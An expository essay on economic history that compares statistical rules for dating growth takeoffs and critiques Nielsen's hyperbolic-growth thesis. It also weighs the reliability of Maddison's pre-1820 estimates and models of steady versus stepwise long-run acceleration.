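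The upturn of 1982 passes the test. British growth rose from 1.1 per cent a year before it to 3.5 per cent in the eight years after, then fell below 2 per cent in the following decade. By the end of those eight years, income was about 18 per cent higher than it would have been at the old rate. The smaller rise in growth that began in 1822 lasted so long that by 1913 income was about twice what the old trend would have produced.

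The Minneapolis Fed essay that updates Rostow's stages requires slower growth over a longer period. A country takes off once it has completed 25 years of growth averaging at least 1 per cent a year. Britain's nineteenth-century rise meets this standard only because the essay based the standard on it, using the 1 per cent annual growth in British income per person between 1823 and 1848. The essay avoids Rostow's phrase "sustained growth" because growth that lasts 25 years often stops later. A country fails after taking off if its growth averages less than 1 per cent a year over another 25 years.

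A 25-year average can include some terrible years. The essay dates China's take-off to 1966, at the end of a period that includes the Second World War, the civil war and the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign of 1958–61. Growth in the other years was fast enough to bring the average above 1 per cent.

The rule also counts one-time shifts in the level of income. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 25 years raises income by 28 per cent, and Crafts and Mills estimate that the Black Death raised English income per head by 36 per cent within about four years. Spread over 25 years, that is 1.2 per cent a year, so under the rule England would have taken off in the fourteenth century. The rise would also pass the eight-year filter, because growth over the eight years from 1348 was about 4.6 per cent a year if the increase was spread evenly over those four years.

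Any absolute threshold is also easier to meet in some periods than in others. If latecomers can borrow existing methods, as Gerschenkron argued, growth of 3.5 per cent was much easier to reach for South Korea in 1962 than for Britain in 1822. The Minneapolis essay similarly argues that take-off becomes easier as the leading country gets richer. A threshold of 1 per cent that singled out Britain in 1848 now excludes hardly anyone. The share of the world's population living in countries that had not taken off fell from more than half in 1960 to less than 2 per cent in 2010.

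### Volatile countries and revised figures

A country with volatile growth is also more likely to pass a fixed threshold by luck. Suppose a country's growth always averages 1.5 per cent a year, but each year brings a permanent shock with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Growth measured over eight years then has a standard error of about 2 points, and the country would meet the first two conditions of the filter by chance in about one year in ten. If the shocks had a standard deviation of 2 points, it would meet them in about one year in 300.

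This may help explain why Hausmann and colleagues found accelerations so hard to predict. Only 14.5 per cent of accelerations coincided with or followed an economic liberalisation, and fewer than one liberalisation in five led to an acceleration. The researchers concluded that most accelerations have small causes particular to each country, but some may have been just runs of good years with no underlying cause.

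*A New Approach for Identifying Growth Accelerations* (Gootjes, de Haan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with India and Zimbabwe. The two countries had similar incomes in the early 1990s, but by 2023 India's income was more than two and a half times Zimbabwe's. In the paper's data, the eight-year filter finds no acceleration in India, where growth rose steadily but never by 2 percentage points over eight years. It finds two in Zimbabwe, in 1968 and 2008. Both followed slumps, and most of the growth in each came from one or two strong years.

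The example also shows how much the data matter. The original study listed an Indian acceleration in 1982, when growth rose from 1.5 to 3.9 per cent, and classed it as sustained. The same filter no longer finds it, probably because the income figures have been revised.

Xu found that such changes were common. Only 45 of the original 83 accelerations appeared in two newer datasets, even when their starting dates could differ by two years. Of the 37 sustained ones, 12 did. Haiti's growth of 12.7 per cent a year from 1990 became a fall of 1.2 per cent in one dataset and 4.5 per cent in the other. Chad's 1973 acceleration also became a decline. Xu had to guess some details of the original dating rule, but this changed the starting years by only a few months on average. Johnson, Larson and colleagues had already warned in *Is Newer Better?* (2009) that revisions of the Penn World Table, the source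 of the original 83 accelerations, affected the results of studies using annual data more than those of studies using longer periods.

Gootjes and de Haan's team replaced the fixed threshold with one for each country:

threshold = ½ × average growth + ½ × standard deviation of growth

The growth threshold is 3 per cent for a country whose growth averages 3 per cent with a standard deviation of 3 points, and 4 per cent for one whose growth averages 1 per cent with a standard deviation of 7 points. Growth must stay above the threshold for at least eight years, though it may dip temporarily if the average around the dip remains high enough. Income at the end must also exceed its level in every year before the start.

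This method finds 134 accelerations in 110 of 181 countries between 1951 and 2023. They lasted 13.4 years on average, and 98 lasted at least ten. India has one, from 2003 to 2019, and Zimbabwe has none. Letting the length vary improves on an eight-year filter, which cannot show when an acceleration ended. But the threshold depends on a country's growth over the whole sample, so new data can change whether growth in the 1960s counts as fast.

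### Break tests with a minimum growth rate

Another way to allow for volatility is to require a statistically significant break. Hausmann and colleagues rejected this because two countries with the same acceleration could get different results if one had more erratic growth. Berg, Ostry and Zettelmeyer (2006), in *What Makes Growth Sustained?*, thought ignoring volatility was the greater problem. They combined the test with a minimum growth rate because a significant break can still be too small to matter.

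They studied growth spells, which begin with a significant upward break, after which growth averages at least 2 per cent a year. A spell ends when a downward break takes growth below 2 per cent or when the data run out. A slowdown from 7 to 4 per cent therefore does not end a spell.

Berg and colleagues used a version of the Bai–Perron method with thresholds simulated for each country's data. With at least five years between breaks, it found 290 breaks in 140 countries, compared with 74 for the standard method. Raising the minimum to eight years cut the number to 171. They had no way to tell which minimum was right, so they used both.

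Latin American and African countries started growth spells about as often as other countries, but their spells were much shorter. Spells of at least eight years lasted about 25 years on average in industrial countries and emerging Asia, and about 14 years in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. Many African spells had begun only in the 1990s and were still under way, which lowers the average. The difference was even larger among completed spells of at least five years, which averaged 5.7 years in sub-Saharan Africa and 18.9 in emerging Asia, although these averages cover only 11 and 7 spells, respectively.

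Regions also differed in how spells ended. Growth afterwards averaged between −1 and 3 per cent a year in rich countries and Asia, while African incomes fell by 3 to 6 per cent a year. Spells lasted longer in countries with more equal incomes, a result also found in the later version of the paper by Ostry, Berg and Zettelmeyer (2008). These patterns suggest that sustaining growth is harder than starting it.

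Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, in *Looking for a Break*, thought that break tests still missed too many breaks in volatile countries. Their "fit and filter" method uses the Bai–Perron procedure only to find the best candidate dates, then accepts or rejects each by the size of the change in growth. The first break in a series must change growth by more than 2 percentage points. A later acceleration must add 3 points if it follows a slowdown, but only 1 point if it follows another acceleration, because speeding up again is harder for an economy that is already growing fast. The same thresholds apply in reverse to slowdowns.

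The fit and filter method finds 314 breaks in 125 countries, while the standard test finds 125 breaks in the same data. In China the standard test detects only the break of the late 1970s. Fit and filter adds a slowdown in 1960 and accelerations in 1968 and 1991. The 1991 acceleration raised growth from 7.8 to 9.6 per cent. Fit and filter also finds accelerations in India in 1993 and 2002. In Canada it excludes a break in 1979 that is statistically significant but changed growth by only about 1 percentage point.

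The results fit these countries' known histories better, but the method no longer protects against chance findings. Whether or not growth changed, the procedure always produces two to four candidate dates, depending on the length of the series. In a volatile country, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 2 or 3 points between two eight-year periods. The rule can also use a rejected break to judge a later one. In Brazil, an acceleration of 2.5 points in 1992 fails because an acceleration that follows a slowdown must reach 3 points. Kar and colleagues still treat it as the previous acceleration when they assess 2002, so a rise of just 1.1 points passes.

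None of these rules requires stagnation beforehand, but Kar and colleagues describe one that does. Joshua Aizenman and Mark Spiegel define a takeoff as growth above 3 per cent for at least five years, starting within ten years of a stagnant period. But they count any five years with average growth below 1 per cent as stagnation, so a long recession would be enough.

The table applies all six rules to the rise in British trend growth after 1822.

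| Rule | Growth required | Increase required | Minimum length | Britain after 1822 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausmann and colleagues | 3.5% | 2 points | 8 years | Fails |
| Minneapolis Fed | 1% | None | 25 years | Passes by construction |
| Gootjes and colleagues | Varies by country | None | 8 years | Almost certainly fails |
| Berg and colleagues | 2% | Any significant increase | 5 or 8 years | Fails |
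| Kar and colleagues | None | 1 to 3 points | 8 years | Fails |
| Aizenman and Spiegel | 3% | From below 1% | 5 years | Fails |

Britain does not qualify under the country-specific threshold because its large income fluctuations raise that threshold. With average growth of 0.3 per cent and a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the threshold would be 1.9 per cent. Britain qualifies only under the rule with a long minimum period and a low growth rate.

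### Faster growth or fewer bad years?

All these rules look for periods of fast growth. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, look instead at the bad years, which Broadberry had already found to be rarer and milder in Britain over time. They argue that this is mainly how countries became rich, and divide average growth into two parts:

g = (share of years with growth × average growth in those years) + (share of years with decline × average change in those years)

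The second part is negative. The table shows both parts for eighteenth-century Britain and for a group of 18 now-rich countries in Europe, North America and Australasia.

| | Britain, 1700–50 | Britain, 1750–1800 | 18 countries, 1820–70 | 18 countries, 1950–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of years with decline | 48% | 46% | about a third | about an eighth |
| Contribution of growing years (points) | 1.48 | 1.34 | 2.47 | 2.72 |
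| Contribution of shrinking years (points) | −1.33 | −0.91 | −1.08 | −0.16 |
| Average growth (% per year) | 0.15 | 0.43 | 1.40 | 2.55 |

In Britain, the contribution of growing years fell during the second half of the century, so all of the improvement in growth came from milder declines. Across the 18 countries, Broadberry and Wallis attribute 79 per cent of the increase in growth to less shrinking and 21 per cent to the growing years.

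Between 1348 and 1870, Italy had more periods of at least three consecutive years of growth than Britain or the Netherlands, but it also had more periods of decline that long. Italy repeatedly lost its gains when growth reversed, while Britain and the Netherlands kept more of theirs and overtook it.

Faster trend growth could still have been important despite these figures. If annual growth rates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.4 per cent and a standard deviation of 4.2 points, growing years contribute 2.47 points to average growth and shrinking years −1.07. With a mean of 2.55 and a standard deviation of 2.3, the contributions are 2.71 and −0.16. These contributions almost exactly match the figures for the 18 countries. The same method reproduces the British contributions if the mean rises from 0.15 to 0.43 and the standard deviation falls from 3.5 to 2.8.

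Broadberry and Wallis point out that a shift of the whole distribution of growth rates would have raised the contribution of growing years, and that a symmetrical narrowing would have left average growth unchanged. Narrowing has no effect on the average because it makes good and bad years milder by equal amounts. Neither change alone fits the data, but the two together fit very well. On this reading, the whole improvement comes from faster trend growth, which is the higher centre of the distribution. It appears as less shrinking because growth also became steadier.

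They could still be right about the cause, since political stability might both raise growth and reduce its fluctuations. In their figures for 1875–2015, 4 per cent of governments in the 18 countries left office through coups, invasions or other irregular means, compared with 25 per cent elsewhere. But this is only a correlation, and prosperity may also make governments more stable.

The argument about shrinking is stronger for today's poorest countries. Between 1950 and 2011, their incomes fell in 37 per cent of years, by an average of about 4.4 per cent. If annual growth rates had followed a bell curve, with growing and shrinking years contributing the same amounts to average growth, incomes would have fallen in 43 per cent of years, by an average of about 3.8 per cent. Actual declines were less frequent but deeper, which fits the collapses that followed many African growth spells. In these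 countries, preventing deep slumps could raise average growth even if good years got no better.

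## Can a smooth curve be mistaken for a takeoff?

The rules for identifying modern growth episodes compare growth in one period with growth in the next. But growth can also speed up a little every year, with no sudden change, and an ordinary chart of the result looks very much like a takeoff. Ron Nielsen, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, argues that economists have mistaken this kind of gradual acceleration in the world economy for a takeoff, and that takeoffs never happened.

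### Growth that rises with size

In exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same however large the economy becomes. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises in proportion to size. Nielsen (2016), in *Interpretations of Hyperbolic Growth*, writes this as

growth rate of S = k × S

where S is the size of the economy and k is a constant. The solution is

S = 1 / (a − kt)

where t is the year and a is a second constant. The denominator shrinks by the same amount every year. It reaches zero in year a/k, the curve's singularity, when S would be infinite.

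Take the curve y = 1000/(2050 − t), which has its singularity in 2050. Its growth rate in any year is 1/(2050 − t).

| Year | Level (y) | Growth per year | Reciprocal (1/y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.05% | 2.05 |
| 1000 | 0.95 | 0.10% | 1.05 |
| 1500 | 1.82 | 0.18% | 0.55 |
| 1750 | 3.33 | 0.33% | 0.30 |
| 1900 | 6.67 | 0.67% | 0.15 |
| 2000 | 20.00 | 2.00% | 0.05 |

A smooth curve can look like a takeoff if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. On one such curve, growth rises from 0.05 to 2 per cent a year between the years 0 and 2000, with no break at any date. The first doubling takes 1,025 years and the fifth, which ends in 1986, takes 64. On a chart with a linear scale, the line rises by about 14 per cent of the chart's height in the first 1,750 years and by two thirds in the last hundred, so it looks flat and then vertical.

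Average growth rates are misleading here too, since the average after 1750 is more than six times the average before it. A test that fits only straight segments on a logarithmic scale would probably detect a break somewhere, because a bent line fits a curve better than a straight one.

The last column suggests a better way to recognise the pattern. The reciprocal of y is 2.05 − 0.001t, so it falls by 0.001 every year and its graph is a straight line. The line would bend downwards if growth suddenly became faster than the hyperbola, and upwards if growth became slower.

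### The search for takeoffs

Nielsen's target is Galor's theory that economies escaped from Malthusian stagnation. To count as the takeoff that the theory describes, according to Nielsen (2016), in *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Absence of Takeoffs*, an event must meet three conditions:

1. It is a prominent change in the pattern of growth.
2. It is a change from stagnation to growth.
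3. It happens when the theory says it should, which Nielsen takes to be around 1750 in developed regions and around 1900 in less developed ones.

A passage "from growth to growth" does not qualify, and Nielsen puts a switch from one hyperbola to a steeper one in that category.

For the search itself, Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, plotted the reciprocals of Maddison's GDP estimates and fitted straight lines to them. These are the results:

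| Region | Years on a hyperbola | Singularity | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1000–1955 | 1972 | Slower growth |
| Western Europe | 1500–1900 | 1929 | Slower growth |
| Eastern Europe | 1000–1890 | 1915 | Slower growth |
| Former USSR | 1–1870 | 1897 | Slower growth |
| Asia | 1000–1950 | 2040 | Faster growth for a time |
| Africa | 1–1820 | 2473 | A steeper hyperbola |
| Africa | 1820–1950 | 1972 | Slower growth |
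| Latin America | 1–1500 (tentative) | 2113 | A decline, then a steeper hyperbola |
| Latin America | 1600–1870 | 1910 | Slower growth |

"Slower" here means slower than the hyperbola, which no economy could follow to infinity. Nielsen found no bend in the world series around 1750 or 1900, and concluded that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of growth, even in western Europe. Nielsen argues that if the reciprocals lie on a straight line, no point on it can mark the end of one kind of growth and the start of another.

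The table does contain accelerations. The constant k for Africa becomes 4.2 times as large around 1820, so output growth in the fitted curves jumps from about 0.15 to 0.66 per cent a year. Nielsen rejects this as a takeoff because output was already growing and because the change came eighty years before the date the theory gives. He attributes the change to intensified colonisation, which enriched settlers at the expense of Africans. But two of the three histories he cites for this cover periods that begin in the 1870s, half a century too late to explain the change.

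The Asian acceleration of 1950 came closer to the expected date. Nielsen calls it small and temporary, and rejects it as a takeoff because Asia too was already growing. In Latin America, the constant k after 1600 was 3.9 times its earlier value, a change that Nielsen links to the Spanish conquest.

### Income per head as a ratio of two curves

Galor's theory is about income per head, which needs separate treatment because its reciprocal does not form a straight line even when output and population are both hyperbolic. Nielsen (2015), in *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the GDP/cap Data*, shows that dividing one hyperbola by another that reaches its singularity later gives a ratio that is flatter at first than either curve and then rises more abruptly. The ratio of two formulas that include no economic mechanism can therefore look like stagnation followed by a takeoff.

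If output has its singularity in year T₁ and population in year T₂, then

growth of income per head = 1/(T₁ − t) − 1/(T₂ − t)

*Mathematical analysis of historical income per capita distributions* (Nielsen, 2016) fits world data with T₁, for output, at 1972 and T₂, for population, at about 2055. By these fits, output in 1750 was growing by 0.45 per cent a year and population by 0.33 per cent, so income per head was growing by 0.12 per cent. The same calculation gives income growth per head of 0.01 per cent in 1000, 0.03 per cent in 1500 and 0.75 per cent in 1900.

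Nielsen compared curves of this type with Maddison's figures for the world and six regions, and again reported no stagnation and no takeoff. He noticed a slight, brief upward disturbance in world income around 1900. In Asia, income rose faster than the curve from about 1950, which he attributes mainly to Japan's growing share of the region's economy. Africa was the exception. Its income per head had been drifting downwards, then began to rise quickly in the nineteenth century. Nielsen writes that "the only such takeoff occurred in Africa", but denies that it was an escape from stagnation, because African output and population had both been growing beforehand.

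### Growing output does not rule out stagnation

That last argument fails. Output and population both grow in a Malthusian economy while income per head stays flat, so evidence that they rose together for centuries cannot refute Malthusian stagnation.

Nielsen's own curves show a great deal of stagnation, in the usual sense of the word. His world curve has income per head rising from about $460 in AD 1 to about $520 in 1500, or 13 per cent in fifteen centuries. (Both amounts are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries.) Growth on the curve does not reach 0.1 per cent a year until about 1720. The African curve falls by some 15 per cent between AD 1 and 1820. After 1840 it rises, by 0.15 per cent a year at first and by more than 0.4 per cent in 1900. If Maddison's African figures were sound, the African curve would be a fairly good example of a move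 from stagnation to growth.

*The Postulate of the Three Regimes of Economic Growth Contradicted by Data* (2016) gives another of Nielsen's reasons for denying stagnation. It argues that Malthusian stagnation should produce strong fluctuations, which should be easy to see because taking reciprocals magnifies small changes in the early figures. But Maddison's only estimates for the first fifteen centuries are for AD 1, 1000 and 1500, which are too few to reveal fluctuations, even one as large as the Black Death.

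More than one mechanism can produce a smooth growth path, contrary to Nielsen's assumption. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke's model has two technologies and still produces a curve with no sharp bend. Growth also builds up gradually in Galor's theory, so the lack of a sharp bend is not enough to refute it.

### Testing the curve instead of the data

To look for a takeoff in income per head, Nielsen calculated the growth rate of the fitted curve and found that it rose without interruption. This result was guaranteed, because the curve is a ratio of two smooth hyperbolas and has no breaks before its singularity. Nielsen argues that the curve fits the data so well that both must have the same growth rate, but this doesn't follow, because a curve can stay close to the level of a series while growing at quite a different rate.

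Western Europe is a good test because Nielsen thinks the Industrial Revolution should have had the most effect there. The table compares growth on his curve with growth in Maddison's figures, as reprinted in *R.I.P. Angus Maddison*, an obituary in the magazine *Reason*. The curve and the figures may cover slightly different groups of countries, which matters more for levels than for growth rates.

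| Period | Growth per year, Maddison's figures | Growth per year, Nielsen's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| 1600–1700 | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.15% | 0.22% |
| 1820–70 | 1.05% | 0.63% |
| 1870–1900 | 1.30% | 1.61% |

A hyperbola accelerates in every period. In Maddison's figures, growth stays at about the same rate for more than three hundred years, then becomes seven times as fast after 1820, with only a modest further increase. That looks much more like a break than a hyperbola. The date also fits a passage in which Galor places the takeoff of developed regions at the beginning of the nineteenth century. Nielsen quotes this passage but tests for a takeoff in 1750.

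The jump at 1820 is not good evidence for Galor either, however, because Maddison assumed some of the steady growth that comes before it.

### How Maddison made the early figures

In his notes for these tables, *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), Maddison warns that the estimates for years before 1820 are less well documented and rely more on conjecture. The best evidence for those centuries is on population. For income per head, he used whatever clues existed, such as the share of people living in towns of more than 10,000. In western Europe this share rose from almost nothing in 1000 to 10.6 per cent in 1800, while in China it rose only from 3 to 3.8 per cent.

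Where Maddison had no clues, he assumed a figure. Brezis (2001) quotes several examples in *The World Economy*, a review of the first book to contain these estimates. Maddison assumed growth of 0.17 per cent a year between 1500 and 1820 for Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden, and 0.1 per cent a year before 1820 for eastern Europe. He put income in the Americas and the lands of the former USSR at roughly $400 a head, his figure for bare subsistence, throughout the first millennium. His figure for what is now the United States is exactly $400 in AD 1, 1000, 1500 and 1600.

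These assumptions undermine the test on total output. If income per head is assumed to be nearly constant, GDP is roughly population multiplied by $400, so its path must resemble that of population. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already found in 1960 that world population grew hyperbolically, and the early part of Nielsen's GDP curve largely repeats that finding.

Gregory Clark made the harshest attack on the figures in *A. Maddison*, a review of a later edition of the estimates, where he calls the numbers before 1820 "fictions". Of 27 income figures for the year 1000, 26 lie between $400 and $450. Clark calculates that $400 would buy about 1,500 calories of bread a day and nothing else, whereas the hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators anthropologists have studied typically eat about 2,340. If Maddison had set subsistence at $700 instead, his estimates would show no growth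 between AD 1 and 1820.

Clark also doubts the evidence from towns. Only 3.5 per cent of English people lived in towns in the mid-sixteenth century, which would suggest that 70 to 80 per cent of the workforce was in farming and other primary production. Men's wills put the share at 60 per cent in 1570. The estimates differ because most craftsmen and traders lived in the countryside.

Clark is not a neutral critic, since he believes that incomes barely rose before the Industrial Revolution. Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, complains that Clark dismisses Maddison's painstaking work because it conflicts with Malthusian logic. The objection has some force against Clark's wider theory, but the data are still missing. If Clark is right about subsistence, income before 1820 was flatter than Maddison thought and the later acceleration was sharper, which would make a smooth curve harder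 to defend.

Maddison's colleagues set up the Maddison Project in 2010 to continue his work. *The Maddison Project* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2014) describes its first revision, which dealt mostly with the years before 1820. The revision changed the estimated income levels for early modern western Europe and confirmed Maddison's levels for Asia. The economic historian Emanuele Felice, quoted in Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, notes that it also added estimates of about $700 a head for the Roman world. Maddison's figure for western Europe in 1500 was only $775.

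In *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, Bolt and van Zanden (2024) describe a newer version, which mainly concerns how to compare income levels between countries. They kept Maddison's 1990 price comparison as the anchor for the historical estimates. They also added a 2011 price comparison for recent decades and a 1909 comparison of Britain and the United States.

The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) includes income estimates from before the Industrial Revolution for 13 countries and reports that the world economy began to accelerate only after 1820. The evidence for those 13 countries is now much better than anything Nielsen or Galor used. For the rest of the world before 1820, claims of either smooth or sudden growth still depend heavily on guesses.

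### What the reciprocal plot hides

Even with perfect data, a reciprocal plot is a poor way to look for a takeoff, because it compresses recent values into a thin strip at the bottom. In the example curve, the vertical axis runs from 2.05 down to zero. Doubling output in 1900 would lower its reciprocal from 0.15 to 0.075 and move the point by less than 4 per cent of the axis, whereas doubling output in year 0 would move the point by half the axis. On Nielsen's plot for the world, doubling output in 1820 would also move the point by less than 4 per cent of the axis.

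Nielsen gives a formula for this effect and presents it as an advantage because it makes small departures in the early figures visible. He also enlarges the later years for most regions and uses logarithmic charts, which make a departure in 1870 easier to see. But looking for a takeoff around 1820 requires precision in the nineteenth century, and the reciprocal plot instead gives precision in the first millennium, where the data are worst.

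Maddison's estimate of world output in AD 1 is 77 per cent above the fitted curve, which shifts the point by more than 40 per cent of the axis. Nielsen starts the line in 1000 and leaves this point out. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) later suggests that output may have peaked around AD 1, as population did when it moved from a fast hyperbola to a slower one. That is possible, but it adds another change of path to a history that is supposed to have been remarkably stable.

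### No rule for a bad fit

Nielsen never says how far the data could stray from the hyperbola before it would be wrong. He doesn't state how large the error in each estimate is likely to be, so he gives no confidence interval for the curve and doesn't test it against a rival. He judges the fits by eye. For western Europe, the estimate for AD 1 is 42 per cent above the curve and the estimate for 1000 is 48 per cent below it, so the fit begins in 1500. For Asia, the estimate for AD 1 is off the curve by 76 per cent, and the fit begins in 1000. Each fit also ends when the data leave the curve, and a region that changes direction gets a second curve. With this much freedom, and only five benchmark years for the world from 1000 to 1820, a good match is not very surprising.

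An error model would also change how much weight each point gets. If every estimate might be wrong by 20 per cent, the reciprocal in the example is uncertain by about 0.2 in year 1000 but only 0.03 in 1900. An ordinary straight-line fit treats the two points as equally reliable, so errors in the early guesses can distort the line.

Nielsen says that the straight line identifies hyperbolic growth "uniquely", but other smooth curves also suit the data. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) describes world output up to 1973 as quadratic-hyperbolic, with the form

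S = C / (T − t)²

where C is a constant and T is the year of the singularity. On this curve the reciprocal is not a straight line, although its square root is. The model also replaces Maddison's income figure for the year 1000 with another scholar's estimate. When one disputed number from the Middle Ages can affect which curve looks best, the data are too weak to single out one formula.

The annual British estimates are a better test, and they do not fit a single hyperbola. On a hyperbola, growth can only speed up, but the trend that Crafts and Mills fitted to income per head slows down sharply in 1707. The long, steady trends that followed in several countries do not fit a hyperbola either. An economy on a hyperbola that grew by 1 per cent a year in 1816 would be infinitely large by 1916. France grew steadily by about 1.3 per cent a year from 1816 until shortly before the Second World War.

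### Hockey sticks and prior stagnation

Nielsen's criticism of the graphs that economists use is stronger. In *The unresolved mystery of the great divergence is solved*, Nielsen (2016) objects to the way Galor and others present Maddison's figures. Several of their charts plot only four dates and join them with straight lines, which creates corners even where the data have none. If we plot the example curve only in years 0, 1000, 1820 and 2000, the line becomes 21 times steeper in 1820, even though growth did not change suddenly in that year.

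A hockey-stick graph shows that most of the increase came recently. That is equally true of a hyperbola, a sudden takeoff and, over a long enough period, steady exponential growth, so the graph is no evidence of a break. A logarithmic scale rules out steady growth, which would appear as a straight line, but a smooth acceleration and a sudden one can still look alike when the data points are centuries apart. To tell them apart, a researcher has to fit both models to the same annual data, with the same allowance for errors, and see which fits better.

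Nielsen is also right that a takeoff from stagnation requires evidence of stagnation, which many accounts assume. That evidence has to concern income per head and come from records of the period. A row of figures near $400 is not evidence if the person who compiled them assumed those values. England before 1663 meets this standard, if the output-based estimates are right. For most of Africa and Asia, nobody yet has a series that could show either stagnation or slow growth.

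## Did the world economy accelerate steadily or in separate jumps?

Most of the world lacks reliable early figures, but several researchers have fitted models to world output or population over 10,000 years or more. They agree that growth has been far faster in the past two centuries than in any earlier period. According to Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, the difference could come from continuous acceleration or from a fundamentally new mode of growth. If growth accelerated steadily, the Industrial Revolution was part of an acceleration that began with the first farms, whereas if it accelerated in jumps, the world economy may have had one or more takeoffs.

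### More people, more ideas

The case for steady acceleration goes back to 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, give its formula as

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is practically a simple hyperbola, on which the growth rate is proportional to population. The curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

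Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave an economic explanation for this pattern. Any number of people can use the same idea, so a larger population benefits from more inventors without having to share out each invention. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, then

growth of productivity = c × population

where c is a constant. In a Malthusian economy, productivity growth settles at α times population growth, where α is the importance of land. Combining the two gives

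growth of population = (c / α) × population

Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other and found faster technological change in those that started with more people. This comparison does not depend on a world total, but it covers few societies, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

David Roodman, an economist then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to world output and added an element of chance. A simplified version of the model in Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is

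growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where y is world output, s and B are constants, and δ is a constant rate of depreciation. Each shock changes y and therefore all later growth, so an epidemic could delay an invention by a thousand years. For world output since 10,000 BC, Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

### Why B does not have to equal 1

Von Foerster's curve and Kremer's model both have a B of about 1, but growth keeps accelerating at any B above zero. Without shocks or depreciation, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes only 1/2^B as long. These doubling times have a finite sum, which the table shows for a first doubling that takes 100 years.

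| B | Rise in the growth rate per doubling | Time until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Never |
| 0.1 | 7% | about 1,490 years |
| 0.55 | 46% | about 315 years |
| 1 | 100% | 200 years |

Economic theory also gives reasons to expect a B below 1. Suppose past discoveries do not help people make new ones, so each person adds a fixed amount to productivity instead of a fixed percentage. The population growth rate is then proportional to population to the power 1 − α, so B is two thirds if α is one third. Evidence against a B of 1 therefore does not refute the idea that growth rises with size.

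Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, mostly tested whether B was 1, and accepted Roodman's criticism that it was more important to test whether B was above zero. Roodman's four estimates for world output, from samples with different starting dates and different spacing after 1950, run from 0.43 to 0.63, all at least ten standard errors above zero. Changing the early data has little effect. Raising or lowering the figures for 10,000 BC by a factor of 2.7, with smaller changes for later dates, moves the preferred estimate to 0.62 or 0.49.

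But all four samples include the Industrial Revolution. If growth had been constant until 1700 and then jumped once, fast growth would still coincide with high output, so the estimate of B would still be positive. Garfinkel therefore ran a simpler regression on population data ending in 1700. The confidence interval for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both constant growth and fairly strong acceleration.

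### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, modelled the same history as a few long periods of growth at a constant rate, which he calls growth modes (*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, 1998, revised 2000). In the first version of the model, world output is the sum of four quantities, each growing at its own constant rate from the start. The fastest-growing quantity is tiny for most of history but eventually becomes larger than the others.

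That sum needs an extra mode between farming and industry, which Hanson found hard to interpret. The second version omits that mode and combines the others more flexibly, so the change from one to the next can be sudden or slow.

| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Largest mode from (sum) | Doubling time (flexible) | Largest mode from (flexible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
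| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

For an old mode x and a new mode z, the flexible version is

output = (x^a + z^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. A very large a makes the switch almost instant, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hunting and farming competed for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

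Growth in this model is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates. The weight on the new mode rises from 10 to 90 per cent in

2 × ln 9 / (a × difference in growth rates)

years. For industry that is 4.39 / (0.094 × 0.109), or about 430 years, starting around 1805. So Hanson's preferred model has growth rising smoothly through the whole industrial era, much as it does in Roodman's. The two accounts differ more clearly about the farming era, when growth was constant according to Hanson and slowly rising according to Kremer.

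Roodman objects that, taken literally, Hanson's model has every economic revolution already under way two million years ago. In the model's first version, the industrial mode's output in the year 1000 is less than a billionth of a billionth of its 1903 level, which is too small to describe any real activity. Hanson offers a better interpretation, in which a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or density, but the fitted equations contain no such threshold.

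### Garfinkel's phase transition

Garfinkel favours a looser version of the jump account, called a phase transition. In this version, some barrier to growth fell or some new feedback began around the Industrial Revolution, and the economy moved fairly quickly from slow to fast growth. Garfinkel thinks earlier growth was probably irregular but limited by a rough ceiling.

China had something like thirty times as many people as Britain, yet most of the key inventions came from Britain. If population were the main source of progress, an industrial revolution would have been more likely in China. Institutions can also matter much more than size, since South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history. Before fossil fuels, nearly all energy came from plants and the animals that ate them, which made it hard to raise energy use per person.

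Roodman replies that economists count institutions as part of technology, and that institutions may improve faster in a larger population because more societies experiment and copy each other. That could reconcile Kremer's theory with the British case, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any cause of growth can then count as technology.

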